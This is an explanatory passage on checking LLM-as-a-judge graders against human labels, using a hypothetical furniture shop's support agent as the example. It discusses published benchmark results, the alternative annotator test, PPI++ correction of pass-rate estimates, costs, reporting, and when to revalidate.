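
The same complaint-handling benchmark is the closest published case to the shop's. It has 2,500 invented complaints, based on real ones, about airlines, hotels, restaurants, shops, and ride-hailing and delivery services. Three people graded 200 of the resulting dialogues from 1 to 5, and Ng and colleagues compared five candidate judges with the combined human grades. The table shows two of the three qualities. The error is the average distance between the judge's score and people's:

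| Judge | Treatment of the customer: correlation | Treatment: error | Fair outcome: correlation | Fair outcome: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.83 | 0.35 | 0.79 | 0.37 |
| GPT-4o | 0.87 | 0.34 | 0.77 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.84 | 0.30 | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.55 |

The researchers chose GPT-5 because it did well on all three qualities. It is a less obvious choice for grading tone alone, because GPT-4o ranked the dialogues more like people did, and GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, came closest to people's actual scores. The Llama and Qwen models ranked dialogues almost as well as GPT-5, but they tended to give high scores and had twice its error on treatment of the customer.

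Ng and colleagues also had four judges score the same dialogues and found that each one favoured agents from its own model family, though GPT-5 did so the least. This matters to a company whose agent and judge come from the same developer.

This is better practice than most, but the shop did more. The benchmark reports the judge's scores without correcting for the judge's errors, and average agreement over 200 dialogues doesn't show how often the judge misses a badly treated customer.

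HealthBench validated its grader on a much larger scale. Borgohain and Mariathas report that GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as often as physicians agreed with each other, 55% to 75% of the time in both cases. Its macro F1, an accuracy measure that gives "met" and "not met" verdicts equal weight, was 0.709.

HealthBench's criteria don't transfer everywhere, however. Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026), in *JHealthBench-L*, adapted 79 of its consultations for Japan. In a chest pain case, the translated rubric still required answers to tell the patient to call a Brazilian emergency number. None of 54 chatbot answers met this criterion, but 48 did once it had the Japanese number. The average score over all the consultations rose by less than 3 points, so a developer looking only at averages would hardly have noticed that many individual verdicts were wrong. The furniture shop would face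 a similar risk if it borrowed a tone rubric from a bank.

The Japanese group also collected new labels from physicians and tested nine judge set-ups on 997 of them. Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small open model, did best with its step-by-step reasoning turned off, reaching an F1 of 0.85. The far more powerful GPT-6.1-Sol came last with 0.80. The top four scores were too close to rank, so the result doesn't prove that Qwen is the best judge of medical advice. But a company that picks the most powerful model without testing it may pay more for a worse judge.

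All nine set-ups beat the agreement of 0.76 between individual physicians. This comparison favours the judges, because the physicians had settled their disagreements before the labels became the standard. In *MeditronFO*, Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues used an even easier standard. They checked their judge on 576 comparisons on which the clinicians had agreed unanimously, so the kappa of 0.58 is little evidence of how well it handles hard cases. They also graded "clarity and completeness" as one quality, so readers can't tell whether a model became clearer or just said more.

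### The alternative annotator test

These studies all had to decide whether a certain level of agreement was good enough. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, replace that decision with a statistical test. It asks whether the judge represents a group of people at least as well as one of its members does. It needs at least three people and 50 to 100 items:

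1. Set one person aside. For each item, count how many of the remaining people agree with the judge, and how many agree with the person set aside.
2. Work out how often the judge did at least as well as that person, and how often the person did at least as well as the judge. A tie counts for both.
3. Test whether the judge's figure is significantly higher than the person's, after subtracting an allowance from the person's figure because people cost more.
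4. Repeat this for every person, with a correction for running several tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of them.

Suppose two people and the judge accept a reply, and a third person rejects it. If we leave out the third person, the judge agrees with both remaining people and the third person agrees with neither, so the judge wins. If we instead leave out one of the first two, the remaining two people disagree with each other. The judge and the person left out each agree with one of them, so they tie.

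At least one of six models passed with at least one of four kinds of prompt on nine of the ten datasets that Calderon and colleagues tried, though that is a generous way of counting. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller picture, using a newer version of the test that doesn't need the same people to label every item. This version replaces one human label per item with the judge's and checks that agreement within the group doesn't fall by more than a small margin. Over 20 datasets, models passed in 71 of 201 cases, or 95 if each used its best prompt. So judges as good as another person are common, but a developer can't assume that a particular model is one. About 100 items were often enough to tell whether a model passed.

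In *BenGER*, a benchmark of German legal reasoning by Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2026), two of six judges passed the original test on solutions written by people. A developer validating a judge for a support agent should run the test on the agent's own replies, because a model writes them.

The shop can't use either test, because it has only two labellers. Even if it could, and its judge passed, it would still need to correct the score. When 82% of replies are acceptable, the judge mislabels only 11% of all replies, and a careful person might do no better. But most of its errors are in the same direction and involve the replies the shop most needs to find. Calderon and colleagues propose a variant for such lopsided labels. The test checks whether a judge could replace a labeller, but the shop needs sensitivity and specificity to work out how the judge's mistakes affect the score.

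### Does validation cost as much as human grading?

The shop paid two people to label 300 replies, and if it needed only a single pass rate, it could have used those labels directly. Having people label 200 randomly chosen replies, without a judge, would have given a margin of error of about 5 points, compared with 8 points using the judge and the correction.

Lee and colleagues worked out when a corrected judge beats human grading with the same number of labels. If half of the replies are acceptable, the judge has to be right at least 85% of the time on both acceptable and unacceptable ones. If 82% are acceptable, as at the shop, the same formula gives a threshold of about 90%. None of the seven current judges they tested on votes from Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, but GPT-4.1 mini was on an easier benchmark.

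There is a better way to combine the two sources when the labelled replies are a random sample. Fiedler recommends a method called PPI++, which starts from the human pass rate and uses the judge only to adjust it:

estimate = human pass rate in the sample + λ × (judge's pass rate on all replies − judge's pass rate in the sample)

If the judge passes fewer replies in the sample than overall, the sample was probably a little worse than usual, so the estimate goes up. The weight λ depends on how closely the judge's verdicts match people's, so a useless judge gets a weight near zero and doesn't make the estimate worse. With human labels on 200 random replies and the shop's judge, the margin would be about 4.5 points. Without the judge, the same margin would take roughly 280 labels. Saving about 80 labels is hardly enough to justify building a judge.

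The judge is better suited to finding bad replies for someone to read. Of the 150 replies it fails, about 109 are really unacceptable. That is nearly three in four, compared with fewer than one in five among replies picked at random. Reading the failed replies is a quick way to learn what the agent does wrong, as long as the shop remembers the 73 unacceptable replies that the judge missed.

The judge can also screen draft prompts. Zheng and colleagues paid about a dollar per judgement. At that rate, having two people label 200 replies costs about $400, or $8,000 if the shop tries 20 prompts before each release. The judge can grade 1,000 replies from each prompt for under $100 in total. The shop can then discard the prompts that do far worse and pay for human labels only on the one or two it might release. It saves money only on the versions it never validates, so it should make no claims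 about those.

### What to report and when to revalidate

The shop could report the result for its first version like this: "We estimate that people would accept the tone of 82% of replies (95% interval 74% to 90%). A language model passed 85% of 1,000 randomly chosen replies, and we corrected this figure for the model's errors. On 200 replies that two people had labelled, it passed 133 of the 140 acceptable ones and failed 36 of the 60 unacceptable ones."

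It should add the name and version of the judge, the full prompt, how the labelled replies were chosen, how often the two people agreed before discussing their differences, and how many replies the judge declined to grade. A comparison of two versions should also state whether each had its own labels. Fiedler advises reporting J for each version, along with the difference and its interval. When J is low or has clearly changed, he recommends making a weaker claim rather than looking for a formula that gives a more favourable result.

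How much work revalidation takes depends on what has changed. If the shop switches to another judge or edits the judge's prompt, it can run the new judge on the old labelled replies, and nobody has to label more. If the agent gets a new model or new style instructions, people have to label some of its new replies. They also have to do this when the customers change, for instance because the shop starts selling in another country or a supplier's strike makes messages angrier than usual. Scheduled re-scoring of a fixed set will reveal a change in the judge, but not a new kind of reply that the judge has never been able to grade.

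The labellers' standards change as well. Each time the shop collects new labels, it should mix in a few dozen old replies without saying which they are. If the labellers now reject apologies they accepted a year ago, the agent's pass rate can fall even though its replies haven't changed. The shop would then have to relabel the old calibration set by the new standard before comparing this year's figure with last year's.
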